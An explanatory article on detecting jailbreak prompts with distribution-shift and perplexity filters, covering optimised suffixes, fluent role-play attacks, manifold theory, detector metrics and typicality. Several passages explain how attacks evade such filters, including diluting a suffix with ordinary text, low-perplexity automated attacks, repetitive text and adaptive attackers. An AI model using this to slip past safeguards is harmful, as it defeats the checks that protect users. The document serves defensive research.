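# Distribution-Shift Detectors for Adversarial Prompts: Why Abnormal Text Is Easier to Flag than Fluent Attacks

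## Jailbreak prompts, abnormal text and the detectors that look for it

A distribution-shift detector learns what normal data look like and flags data that differ. Banks use such detectors to catch card fraud, and factories use them to spot failing machines. Since about 2023, researchers have also applied them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in the hope that prompts written to misuse a model will look different from those of ordinary users. This approach doesn't require a definition of harm or examples of past attacks, but it can flag harmless text that is unusual and miss harmful text that reads like an ordinary prompt.

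### Tokens and jailbreaks

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an invented example, a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.3, "sofa" 0.1 and "although" almost zero after "The cat sat on the". The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when the model makes mistakes on a very large set of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

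The same token probabilities can score text that the model did not write. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) justifies filtering on these probabilities on the grounds that tokens with a low probability in their context are likely to be unnatural or manipulated. Perplexity, the most common score of this kind, is high for surprising text.

Before release, developers usually train a model further so that it refuses certain requests, for instance for help with making weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained model give an answer it should refuse. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and test of defences, put this formally. Let P be the prompt, R the response that the model produces, G the attacker's harmful goal, and JUDGE a function that returns True when R meets G. The attacker looks for the P that makes

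Pr[JUDGE(R, G) = True]

as large as possible. It is a probability because the model draws its tokens at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. The search runs over all strings of tokens, and nothing in the definition requires P to be readable.

Many attacks are unreadable. An optimised suffix is a string of tokens that an attacker finds by automated search and adds to a request. The search tries replacements for the tokens in the string and keeps those that make the model more likely to comply. Because it selects for compliance and not for grammar, the result is usually gibberish made up of word fragments, stray punctuation and bits of code. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such methods and notes that filters against improbable text easily reject their output.

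A fluent attack is a jailbreak in ordinary, readable language. It may set up a role-play, assign the model a persona with unusual permissions, pose a hypothetical case, or spread a goal over several harmless-looking questions. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six defences, calls these attacks "semantic" and defines them by two conditions. The prompt must score like ordinary text, and it must contain no short stretch of tokens whose removal would disarm it. An attack that relies on an optimised suffix fails the second condition, because a defender can cut off the suffix and leave a bare harmful request that the model would probably refuse. A fluent attack works through its meaning, so it has no such part to cut.

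The contrast between abnormal and fluent attacks concerns the finished text, not how the attacker found it. Yi and colleagues also describe automated searches that include readability among their goals, and for a detector, the prompts these searches produce belong with the fluent attacks. Some jailbreaks, such as requests in a cipher or in a language that is rare in safety training, don't fit either category well.

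### Distribution shift and the manifold picture

A distribution here describes which texts appear and how often. Distribution shift means that the texts a system receives come from a different distribution than the texts its builders used to fit or test it. For example, a spam filter fitted to a company's office mail in one country encounters distribution shift when the company opens a branch abroad.

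Researchers often describe this geometrically. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different strings of twenty tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and people would plausibly write only a tiny fraction of them. If all the strings are points in a large room, the plausible ones form a thin, folded sheet inside it. This sheet is called the natural-language manifold, and strings away from it are off-manifold. An optimised suffix usually lies well off the manifold, while a fluent attack lies on it.

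The comparison of ordinary text to a sheet is loose. Token strings are separate objects that form no smooth surface, and the sheet has no sharp edge. Typing errors, chess notation and experimental poetry all lie somewhere near it. The geometry becomes more literal when a model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together and a program can measure the distance between them. Even then, nobody knows the sheet's exact shape, so every detector relies on an approximation, either a sample of texts or the probabilities of a language model.

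Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) go further in *Trust the Typical*, arguing that adversarial prompts must depart from natural language to work. This is a claim about attacks, and it does not follow from the picture.

### Normal compared with what

Text is abnormal only relative to a reference, and the literature uses two that are easy to confuse. The first is natural language in general, meaning anything people plausibly write. The second is benign traffic, the prompts that legitimate users send to one particular system, which is much narrower.

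A customer might ask an airline's booking assistant, in good English, for a sonnet about a lighthouse keeper. A detector that compares the request with natural language at large should let it pass, but one fitted to the airline's logs should flag it, because there may be nothing like it among a million questions about baggage and refunds. Conversely, error logs and blocks of hexadecimal digits are poor English but normal traffic for a programmer's assistant, which receives them all day.

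A result obtained with one reference therefore does not carry over to the other. If a detector separates gibberish suffixes from English prose without error, that does not show whether a role-play jailbreak would stand out in the airline's logs, though it well might. If a detector fitted to those logs flags the role-play, it may be reacting to the unfamiliar subject, in which case it would have flagged the sonnet just as readily. Ganguly and colleagues accept this consequence by including off-topic queries, along with toxic and adversarial ones, in their definition of what the detector should flag.

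Researchers rarely have a company's logs, so they use public collections of prompts as a stand-in for benign traffic, and the choice of collection affects how often a detector appears to flag harmless prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set detectors to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then ran them on harmless prompts that real users had written, taken from ToxicChat. A filter that scores improbable wording flagged between 12% and 17% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model behind it, even though people had written both collections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which describes Google's work to protect its models against instructions hidden in emails and other retrieved documents, warns of a related difficulty, that a single cutoff for improbable text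 may not suit prompts on different topics.

### Shift detectors and safety classifiers

A shift detector, also called an out-of-distribution detector, learns from normal data only. Ganguly and colleagues fitted theirs only to safe prompts, about 40,000 of them from three public collections. A safety classifier learns to distinguish harmful from harmless text using labelled examples of both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers of this type, built at the AI company Anthropic and trained on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

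In principle, a shift detector can flag a new kind of attack if the text falls outside the normal data. It cannot flag a harmful request that falls inside the normal data, and fitting it on more data will not help, because a larger and more varied sample of normal prompts widens the region that counts as normal. In an early experiment, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter for improbable text, which flagged every prompt with an optimised suffix but let through every plainly worded harmful request in the same benchmark. The filter was certain to pass the plain requests, because the researchers had set its cutoff at the highest score among them. A pure shift detector also cannot avoid flagging harmless users who write strangely.

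A safety classifier can recognise a harmful request in everyday wording and can learn to allow a harmless block of code, but it is weak against attacks that resemble nothing in its training data. Classifiers do generalise beyond their examples to some degree, so Ganguly and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe a cat-and-mouse game in which defenders can block only the patterns they already know. In more than 1,700 hours of testing by people who were free to invent new attacks, nobody found a single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions from Anthropic's final system. That result is narrow, though, because all eight questions concerned the one class of weapons that the classifiers were trained on.

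Some designs fall between the two types. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), which covers models that accept both images and text, treats jailbreaks as out-of-distribution inputs but uses both malicious and benign samples to detect them. MTK, one of the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested, compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious examples and flags results that are unusual for benign prompts. On three of four models, one family of suffix attacks had fewer malicious examples among its close neighbours than harmless prompts did. In those cases, although MTK uses malicious examples, it measures departure from the normal pattern in either direction.

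### Where a detector attaches

A system can run checks at several points between receiving a user's prompt and displaying the answer. An input filter checks the prompt, using either the text before the model receives it or the model's internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing the prompt. Using activations requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems. Blocking a prompt with an input filter also saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

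An output monitor checks the model's answer. Wang and colleagues point out that jailbreaks aim at harmful outputs by definition, so the monitor may still catch an attack when a disguised prompt has got past the filter. Waiting for the full answer adds delay, but a monitor can also run during generation. Ganguly and colleagues ran their shift detector this way, checking as often as every 20 tokens, and report less than 6% additional computing time.

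A joint detector reads the prompt and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues switched to this design, which they call an exchange classifier, after attackers got answers past a monitor that read only outputs. An answer full of code words can look harmless without the prompt that defined them.

A shift detector or a safety classifier can sit at any of these points, and a system can use several. Adding detectors helps less when they fail on the same prompts. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, cautions that detectors built from language models may share failures with the model they monitor.

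### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each text a score and flag the text when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a tester runs 200 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts through an input filter and gets these counts (invented for illustration):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Benign prompts | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks flagged, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts flagged, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are in real use. Researchers often accept 5% in academic tests, but Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations.

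A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign prompts. Suppose the tester lowers it until the filter flags 190 of the 200 attacks, and the filter then also flags 180 of the 1,000 benign prompts. The false positive rate at 95% detection is 18%. Papers write this as FPR@95, and a lower value is better. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking.

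A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a given threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK, applied to Llama-2, had an AUROC of 0.942 on one family of suffix attacks. It caught only 11.4% of those attacks at a threshold that flagged 5.4% of real users' harmless prompts, but caught all of them at a slightly looser threshold that flagged 7.6%. Most of the attacks scored just below the first cutoff, which AUROC doesn't show because it averages over all thresholds.

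The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Of the 40 attacks that passed the filter in the table, the model might refuse 30 on its own and answer 10. The attack success rate with the filter active is then 10 out of 200, or 5%. This rate means little without the rate for the same attacks with no filter. Pratap and colleagues sent 100 fluent attacks to each of six models with no defence active, and four of the models refused every one. Even a detector that never flagged anything could have had an attack success rate of zero on those four models. The rate also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of giving usable help.

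Finally, a test result applies to the kind of attacker tested. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and optimises against it, but Pratap and colleagues and Tehabsim and colleagues both tested published jailbreaks that nobody had tuned to their detectors. Poor detection of such prompts counts heavily against a detector, while good detection is weaker evidence in its favour because it doesn't show how the detector would perform against an adaptive attacker.

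## The argument that attacks outside natural language are easier to flag

Attackers often trigger a shift detector without knowing it exists, because they search for prompts that work and ignore how the prompts read. Defenders generalize from this to argue that a threshold on improbable text stops the easiest attacks and limits attackers to text that people plausibly write. Some steps of this argument are matters of logic, but others are claims about language models and attackers that need evidence.

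### The argument in five steps

1. Safety training covers natural text. Developers teach a model to refuse by means of readable examples, so its refusals are most reliable on readable prompts.
2. An unconstrained search for a jailbreak ends in strings that nobody writes.
3. Such strings have a low probability under normal data.
4. A threshold on that probability therefore catches them and flags few benign prompts.
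5. So an attack that passes must lie in the region that the detector accepts.

Step 5 is true by definition. A detector accepts whatever it does not flag, so an attack that gets past it lies in the accepted region. This holds even for a detector that flags every prompt containing the letter q. The step matters only if the accepted region is small and consists mostly of natural text.

Step 4 follows from step 3 if the strings are less probable than nearly all benign prompts. Low absolute probability isn't enough, because every long text has it. At a perplexity of 20, a harmless 100-token email has a probability of about 1 in 10^130. Detectors therefore compare averages per token, and the threshold works only as well as those averages separate the strings from benign prompts.

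The first three steps are empirical. Step 1 gets some support from a known kind of failure that *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls mismatched generalization, in which the safeguards do not cover some unsafe queries and the model answers them from what it learned in its original training. But these queries can be in plain language. For example, the paper describes a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question, which may get through. Step 1 can therefore claim only that safety training works better on natural text than on other inputs.

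Step 2 relies on natural strings being a tiny fraction of all strings, so a search that rewards only compliance is unlikely to end on one. This is a tendency, since a search that starts from a readable prompt and changes little may produce another readable prompt. It no longer holds once the attacker also rewards readability, as in some of the methods that *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) lists.

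Direct evidence from language models supports steps 3 and 4. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) report in *LatentBreak* that a simple perplexity filter can detect existing jailbreaks built on optimised suffixes or long templates, but that automated attacks with low perplexity can evade it.

The five steps show only where the surviving attacks lie. They do not support the stronger claim by Ganguly and colleagues that every successful attack is off-manifold, which would mean that no attack in the accepted region works.

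Because the accepted region only approximates natural language, it may also include strings that nobody writes, so an attacker could still use some text outside natural language without being flagged.

### The likelihood ratio and the total variation bound

Let b(x) be the probability that a benign user sends the text x, and a(x) the probability that an attacker sends it. A detector flags a set F of possible texts and passes the rest. Its true positive rate is the sum of a(x) over F, and its false positive rate is the sum of b(x) over F.

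A defender who knew both distributions could rank every text by the likelihood ratio, a(x)/b(x), and flag the texts above a cutoff. No other test catches more attacks at the same false positive rate, a basic result in statistics known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Each text added to F raises the detection rate by a(x) and the false positive rate by b(x), so the defender should add the texts with the highest ratio first.

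A shift detector estimates b but not a, and flags texts for which b(x) is low. If a(x) is equal for all texts, this gives the same ranking as the likelihood ratio, because the ratio is then highest where b is lowest. The detector is therefore ideal against an attacker who chooses prompts uniformly at random from all possible strings. Optimised suffixes are not spread evenly, but most of them fall where b is close to zero, so the detector works nearly as well against them. An attacker who writes fluent prompts concentrates on text that benign users also send, so the ranking by b can be badly wrong.

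*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case in which a score based only on the normal distribution does as well as any detector could. In that case, the other distribution lies entirely where normal text is improbable, as unconstrained attacks do according to steps 2 and 3.

There is also a limit on all detectors, including those that use a perfect estimate of a. It depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which measures how little they overlap:

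TV(a, b) = the sum of a(x) − b(x) over all texts for which a(x) is larger than b(x).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no text in common. For a detector that flags the set F, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is the sum of a(x) − b(x) over F. That sum is largest when F contains exactly the texts for which the difference is positive, and its value is then TV(a, b). Hence, for any detector,

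true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(a, b).

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, derive this inequality from Le Cam's lemma and note that a likelihood-ratio test attains it. Their subject is again machine-written text, but the derivation holds for any two distributions. The inequality also implies that the AUROC cannot exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

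An invented example shows how much the limit can vary between attacks. Suppose a detector sorts every prompt into one of three regions, and the shares are as follows:

| Region | Benign traffic | Suffix attack | Fluent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ordinary prose | 0.979 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Role-play | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The suffix attack is more common than benign traffic only in the gibberish region, so the total variation distance is 0.95 − 0.001 = 0.949. A detector that flags only gibberish reaches this bound, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The highest possible AUROC is 0.999.

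Role-play is the only region that holds a larger share of the fluent attack than of benign traffic, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.30 − 0.020 = 0.28. Flagging all role-play catches 30% of the attacks and 2% of the benign prompts. The other 70% of the attacks are in ordinary prose, and a detector that can only tell these regions apart cannot catch them without also flagging nearly 98% of benign prompts. The AUROC cannot exceed 0.741.

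The defender loses very little here by having no information about attacks. A shift detector that flags the rarest regions of benign traffic would flag gibberish first and role-play next. With both flagged, it catches 30% of fluent attacks at a false positive rate of 2.1%. The difference between these rates is 0.279, close to the maximum of 0.28. The remaining fluent attacks are hard to catch because they overlap with normal use. Real filters may do worse because many score single texts rather than regions. A role-play prompt can be as probable per token as a plain question, in which case a filter that flags improbable wording lets the whole role-play region through.

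The bound for fluent attacks also depends on what an app's users normally write. If the same attacker targets an interactive fiction app, where benign traffic is 0.001 gibberish, 0.699 ordinary prose and 0.300 role-play, the distance for the suffix attack remains 0.949 because gibberish is still rare. The distance for the fluent attack falls to 0.001 because role-play is common among this app's users.

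The figure of 0.28 limits only detectors that use no more detail than the three regions. Dividing the regions more finely can never reduce the total variation distance and usually increases it. Attackers and benign users both write ordinary prose, but attackers ask for things that benign users rarely request, so the distance between the two distributions over full texts could be close to 1. Safety classifiers use this difference, but a shift detector cannot tell a harmful rare subject from a harmless one.

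### The off-manifold conjecture in image recognition

The idea behind the argument predates jailbreaks. In 2013, several research groups found that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. According to the off-manifold conjecture, these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, fool the classifier because they leave the low-dimensional manifold on which natural images lie. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) traces the conjecture to a 2016 paper by Tanay and Griffin.

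Testing whether an image has left a manifold is hard when nobody knows the manifold's shape. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by building a dataset with a known manifold. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates at random. For any altered image, they could compute the nearest image the program could draw. They then attacked 1,000 test images with small pixel changes that did not have to stay on the manifold. The nearest drawable image was almost always the original one, and the distance to it was about the size of the whole change. The attacks had therefore left the manifold almost at right angles. The researchers saw the same pattern on a set of handwritten characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

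Next they searched along the manifold by changing properties such as a letter's rotation instead of its pixels. They also found adversarial examples there, but with significantly more difficulty. The changes made visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. They also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more training data, the classifiers made fewer ordinary errors and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of unconstrained attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on normal inputs that the classifier had not learned to handle.

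If jailbreaks behave the same way, a fluent attack is an ordinary failure of safety training on text it should have covered. Broader training should then make such failures rarer, but it would do little against optimised suffixes. The parallel is loose, because an image attack must stay close to a given picture, while a jailbreak writer can choose any text.

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, distinguish two ways an image can be abnormal, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the normal data. A photograph from another collection lies outside this dataset but still on the manifold of natural images, while a photograph with an added distortion will probably lie off the manifold. For prompts, benign traffic corresponds to the dataset and natural language to the manifold. They explain that an attacker might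 prefer to leave the manifold because a classifier's decision boundaries, the surfaces where its answer changes from one label to another, extend into the surrounding space and may be much easier to reach there. They argue that no defence can entirely rule out attacks on the manifold, because the classifier will always make some errors on natural images.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a reason why the boundary is so close. They picture natural images as a flat sheet in a three-dimensional room, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered over it. In their model, training first pulls the decision boundary down until it almost coincides with the sheet. It then presses shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it runs just below each group of cats and just above each group of guacamoles, or the reverse.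 This is easier than building a vertical wall between the two kinds of image, because the training images all lie on the sheet and the boundary can use the space above and below. An attacker can turn a cat into a guacamole by moving the image slightly up or down, and the change looks like noise because it does not point towards any real picture of guacamole.

The dimpled manifold model could explain step 1. Safety training checks refusals only on text written or generated for the purpose, and the language model's behaviour on other strings can be arbitrary. However, Shamir and colleagues experimented on images, and token strings cannot be changed by tiny amounts as images can. The dimpled manifold model also implies that training a classifier on adversarial examples deepens the dimples and makes the most effective direction of attack run partly along the manifold. Attacks on robust classifiers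 would then look less like noise, which would make them harder to flag.

Even if attacks leave the manifold, a detector fitted only to normal data may not detect them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019) projected a classifier's internal activations for handwritten digits onto a map of a few dimensions. When they fitted the map to natural images alone, it did not separate adversarial images from natural ones. It separated them well once they included adversarial images in the fitting. They regard the result as support for the manifold hypothesis, and it may be, but their successful detector is not a pure shift detector because it was built with adversarial examples. They also tested it only against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

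Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had already re-tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who took the detector into account, and all ten failed. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The detectors' designers had wrongly believed that certain properties were intrinsic to adversarial examples.

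This is compatible with the findings of Stutz and colleagues, who measured where attacks end up when they are not constrained to the manifold. An attacker trying to evade a detector only has to produce an input that the detector accepts, and the evidence from 2017 suggests that detectors accepted inputs well outside the range of natural images. Malinin and Gales later reported that their detector was hard to evade even for an attacker with full knowledge of it. They had trained it on both normal and abnormal images, and they ran the test themselves.

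### A test on text

Nguyen and Luu asked whether the conjecture also holds for language. Since text is discrete, they worked with embeddings, the vectors that a language model computes to represent whole texts. Their system, Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD), estimates how far an embedding lies from those of natural texts in three stages:

1. A language model converts the text into an embedding t.
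2. A generative model, trained beforehand on the embeddings of natural texts, produces a number of artificial embeddings of the same kind. A second network first picks out the cluster of texts to which t seems to belong, and the generative model draws its candidates from that cluster.
3. The system keeps the candidate closest to t, which the researchers write as t̂ and treat as the projection of t onto the manifold.

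The distance measure is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two vectors:

d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖₂.

If the conjecture holds for text, d should be small for natural texts and large for adversarial ones. The researchers tested this on IMDB film reviews, using an automated attack that replaces words until a classifier misjudges whether a review is positive or negative. The attack could change at most a tenth of a review's words and had to keep its meaning close to the original.

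Replacing words might push an embedding off the manifold even without an attack. To check for this, Nguyen and Luu made a control version of each review by replacing words with random synonyms at the same average rate as the attack. The distances of the control reviews were nearly identical to those of the untouched reviews, whereas the distances of the adversarial reviews were clearly larger. This held for all three language models they tried, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. So the attacker's choice of words moved the embeddings, not replacement itself. They show this with histograms and give no detection rate or false positive rate for a threshold on d.

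Their figures concern a different use of the same projection. TMD does not reject a suspicious text but classifies t̂ in place of t, on the assumption that the projection undoes the attack. Accuracy on IMDB under the same attack was as follows:

| Classifier | Clean reviews, no defence | Clean reviews, TMD | Under attack, no defence | Under attack, TMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.15% | 92.17% | 1.0% | 33.7% |
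| RoBERTa | 93.24% | 93.26% | 0.1% | 51.6% |
| XLNet | 93.59% | 93.62% | 1.4% | 21.3% |

On a set of news articles, TMD raised accuracy under attack by 23, 19 and 26 percentage points for the three classifiers, averaged over three attacks. On IMDB, the improvement was large and accuracy on clean reviews did not fall, but BERT still misclassified about two thirds of the attacked reviews. TMD was usually better than the three rival defences, but with XLNet on IMDB, a defence that trains on synonym substitutions did better, reaching 26.6%.

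Accuracy under attack depends heavily on how well the generative model approximates the manifold. Natural texts form separate clusters in the embedding space, but in a further experiment the researchers replaced their model with a similar one that can represent only a single connected surface. Accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed, while BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3% and RoBERTa's from 51.6% to 2.9%. Tests that use only normal data can therefore miss a poor approximation.

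The experiment used small text classifiers that choose between a few labels, not chatbots. The attacker had to preserve the meaning of a given review, and none of the attacks tried to keep d small. The result still adds to the five-step argument because the altered reviews had abnormal embeddings even though they were close to the originals in wording and meaning. Text that is on the manifold for a reader can therefore be off it in a model's representation, so a detector that uses embeddings may catch some attacks that a filter on improbable wording would miss.

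*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced the MTK detector, applies the manifold idea to jailbreaks. It assumes that a language model's activations at each layer lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and reports that jailbreaks tend to move back and forth between the benign and the malicious examples from layer to layer. Because MTK needs the malicious examples, this is weak evidence for detectors that use only normal data. The paper also notes that simple distances between embeddings can identify hand-written jailbreaks such as DAN, a famous role-play prompt, with near-perfect accuracy. Some readable attacks are evidently easy to recognise this way, at least when they follow a well-known template.

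### Why high probability does not make a text normal

Steps 3 and 4 use low probability as a sign of abnormality. Abnormal inputs can also be highly probable under a model, although many researchers assumed for a long time that probable inputs were normal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that assigns a probability density to every possible image, on the photographs in CIFAR-10. They then scored other images in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image. Pictures of house numbers from SVHN, a collection not used in training, averaged 2.389, which made them more probable under the model than new photographs from CIFAR-10, which averaged 3.464.

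The house numbers were thus more probable under the model than images of the kind it was trained on. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that flagged low-density images would have flagged frogs and trucks before house numbers. The researchers found the same reversal when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833), and again with two other types of model. The reversal did not occur when they trained a model on house numbers and tested it on the photographs.

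Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain the reversal with the typical set, the region that contains nearly all samples from a distribution but may not contain the most probable points. If a biased coin lands heads nine times out of ten, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are so many such sequences that together they occur 13% of the time. Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would rightly suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable with this one.

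The formal definition uses entropy, written H, which is the average surprise of a sample, where surprise means −log p(x). A series of N independent samples belongs to the typical set if its average surprise is within a small margin ε of the entropy:

|−(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H| ≤ ε.

For large N, the probability that a series satisfies this condition is greater than 1 − ε. The margin must be two-sided because a series can fall outside the set by being too surprising or too predictable. The same effect occurs in images. If a program draws each of an image's 3,072 values from a bell curve centred on medium grey, the single most probable image is plain grey, but the program almost never produces anything like it. Nearly all its images lie in a thin shell about √3,072, or 55, standard deviations from plain grey.

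Repetitive text is the nearest equivalent in language. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model assigns a high probability to further repeats. *DharmaOCR* (2026) cites work by Holtzman and colleagues in which the probability of a repeated phrase grew with each new occurrence. For example, if a sentence appears 20 times in a row, and its tokens have an average probability of 0.05 in the first copy and 0.95 in all the later ones, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.2, compared with 20 for a single copy. Yet hardly anyone would write such a text. Programs that always pick the most probable next token tend to produce this kind of loop. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that 43% of the short word sequences in such output were repeats, against 0.5% in human writing.

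A filter that flags only high perplexity therefore accepts some text that is plainly off-manifold. As a remedy, Nalisnick and colleagues propose a two-sided test that computes the average surprise of one or more inputs, subtracts the average over the training data, and flags the inputs if the difference is too large in either direction. They set the allowed difference by resampling normal data held out from training. In their experiments, the test detected out-of-distribution images in several of the cases that density thresholds had missed, but the results varied drastically between types of model.

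Other researchers doubt that typicality solves the problem in general. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the typical set is hard to define beyond simple cases, such as samples with independent components, and that the mathematical guarantees cover only certain families of distributions. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that the difficulty would remain even with a perfect model of normal data. Density is probability per unit of volume, so describing the same data in coordinates that stretch one part of the space lowers the density there. A density threshold can therefore flag different inputs depending on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This objection applies to detectors that estimate a density over embeddings. It does not apply directly to perplexity filters, because token strings are discrete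 and have probabilities rather than densities.

The two-sided test also has a weakness that matters more for fluent attacks than for gibberish. Nalisnick and colleagues show that, given enough data, their test will detect any other distribution unless its typical set lies inside the model's. They add that the risk of missing one grows with entropy, because a more varied distribution has a larger typical set. An assistant that receives code, poems, homework and role-play has very varied traffic, and a persuasive request in good English may well be about as predictable as the rest.

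## Input filters that score how improbable a prompt is

A perplexity filter is the simplest detector that relies on attacks being improbable text. It needs a threshold and a scoring model, which is a language model that reports token probabilities. Two groups published tests of such filters in August and September 2023, soon after Zou and colleagues released code for GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a search method whose suffixes worked on ChatGPT and other chatbots.

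### From token probabilities to a decision

The filter works in five steps:

1. The scoring model reads the prompt and gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it.
2. The filter takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability. The result is the token's surprise, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of 3 nats, and one with a probability of 1 in 8,100 has a surprise of 9.
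3. It adds up the surprises and divides the sum by the number of tokens.
4. It raises e to the power of this average, which gives the perplexity.
5. It flags the prompt if the perplexity exceeds the threshold.

For a prompt x of n tokens, the formula is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a series of draws from 20 equally likely tokens. The exponential in step 4 doesn't change the ranking of prompts, so some researchers skip it and set their threshold on the average surprise.

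The average in step 3 can hide a short abnormal stretch. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each, followed by a 20-token suffix at 9 nats each. The ordinary tokens alone have a perplexity of about 20. Adding the suffix brings the total to 240 + 180 = 420 nats, or 4.2 per token, which raises the perplexity only to about 67. If the attacker puts 480 ordinary tokens before the same suffix, the average falls to 3.24 nats and the perplexity to about 26.

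A windowed filter avoids this dilution. It computes the perplexity of each short stretch of the prompt separately and flags the prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. A window that covers only the suffix has a perplexity of e⁹, or about 8,100, however much ordinary text comes before it.

The window has to fit inside the abnormal stretch. Many filters cut the prompt into consecutive, non-overlapping windows. If the windows are 20 tokens long and a 20-token suffix starts halfway through one, it fills half of that window and half of the next. Both windows then average 6 nats per token, a perplexity of about 400. With 10-token windows, at least one window always falls entirely within the suffix.

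Short windows cause more false positives because a harmless prompt gets many more chances to trigger the filter. A 500-token prompt contains 50 non-overlapping windows of ten tokens. If each window of normal text has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the chances are independent, the filter flags about 5% of harmless prompts of this length.

### The first tests, in 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to score 1,407 prompts they had generated with GCG. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. The rest scored above 200, except for a group that the researchers set aside because they found no sign that the prompts worked. These prompts still contained the search's starting text, a row of 20 exclamation marks, and had a perplexity below 18. A filter that flags only high perplexity would miss repetitive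 text like this, a failure that the typical set explains.

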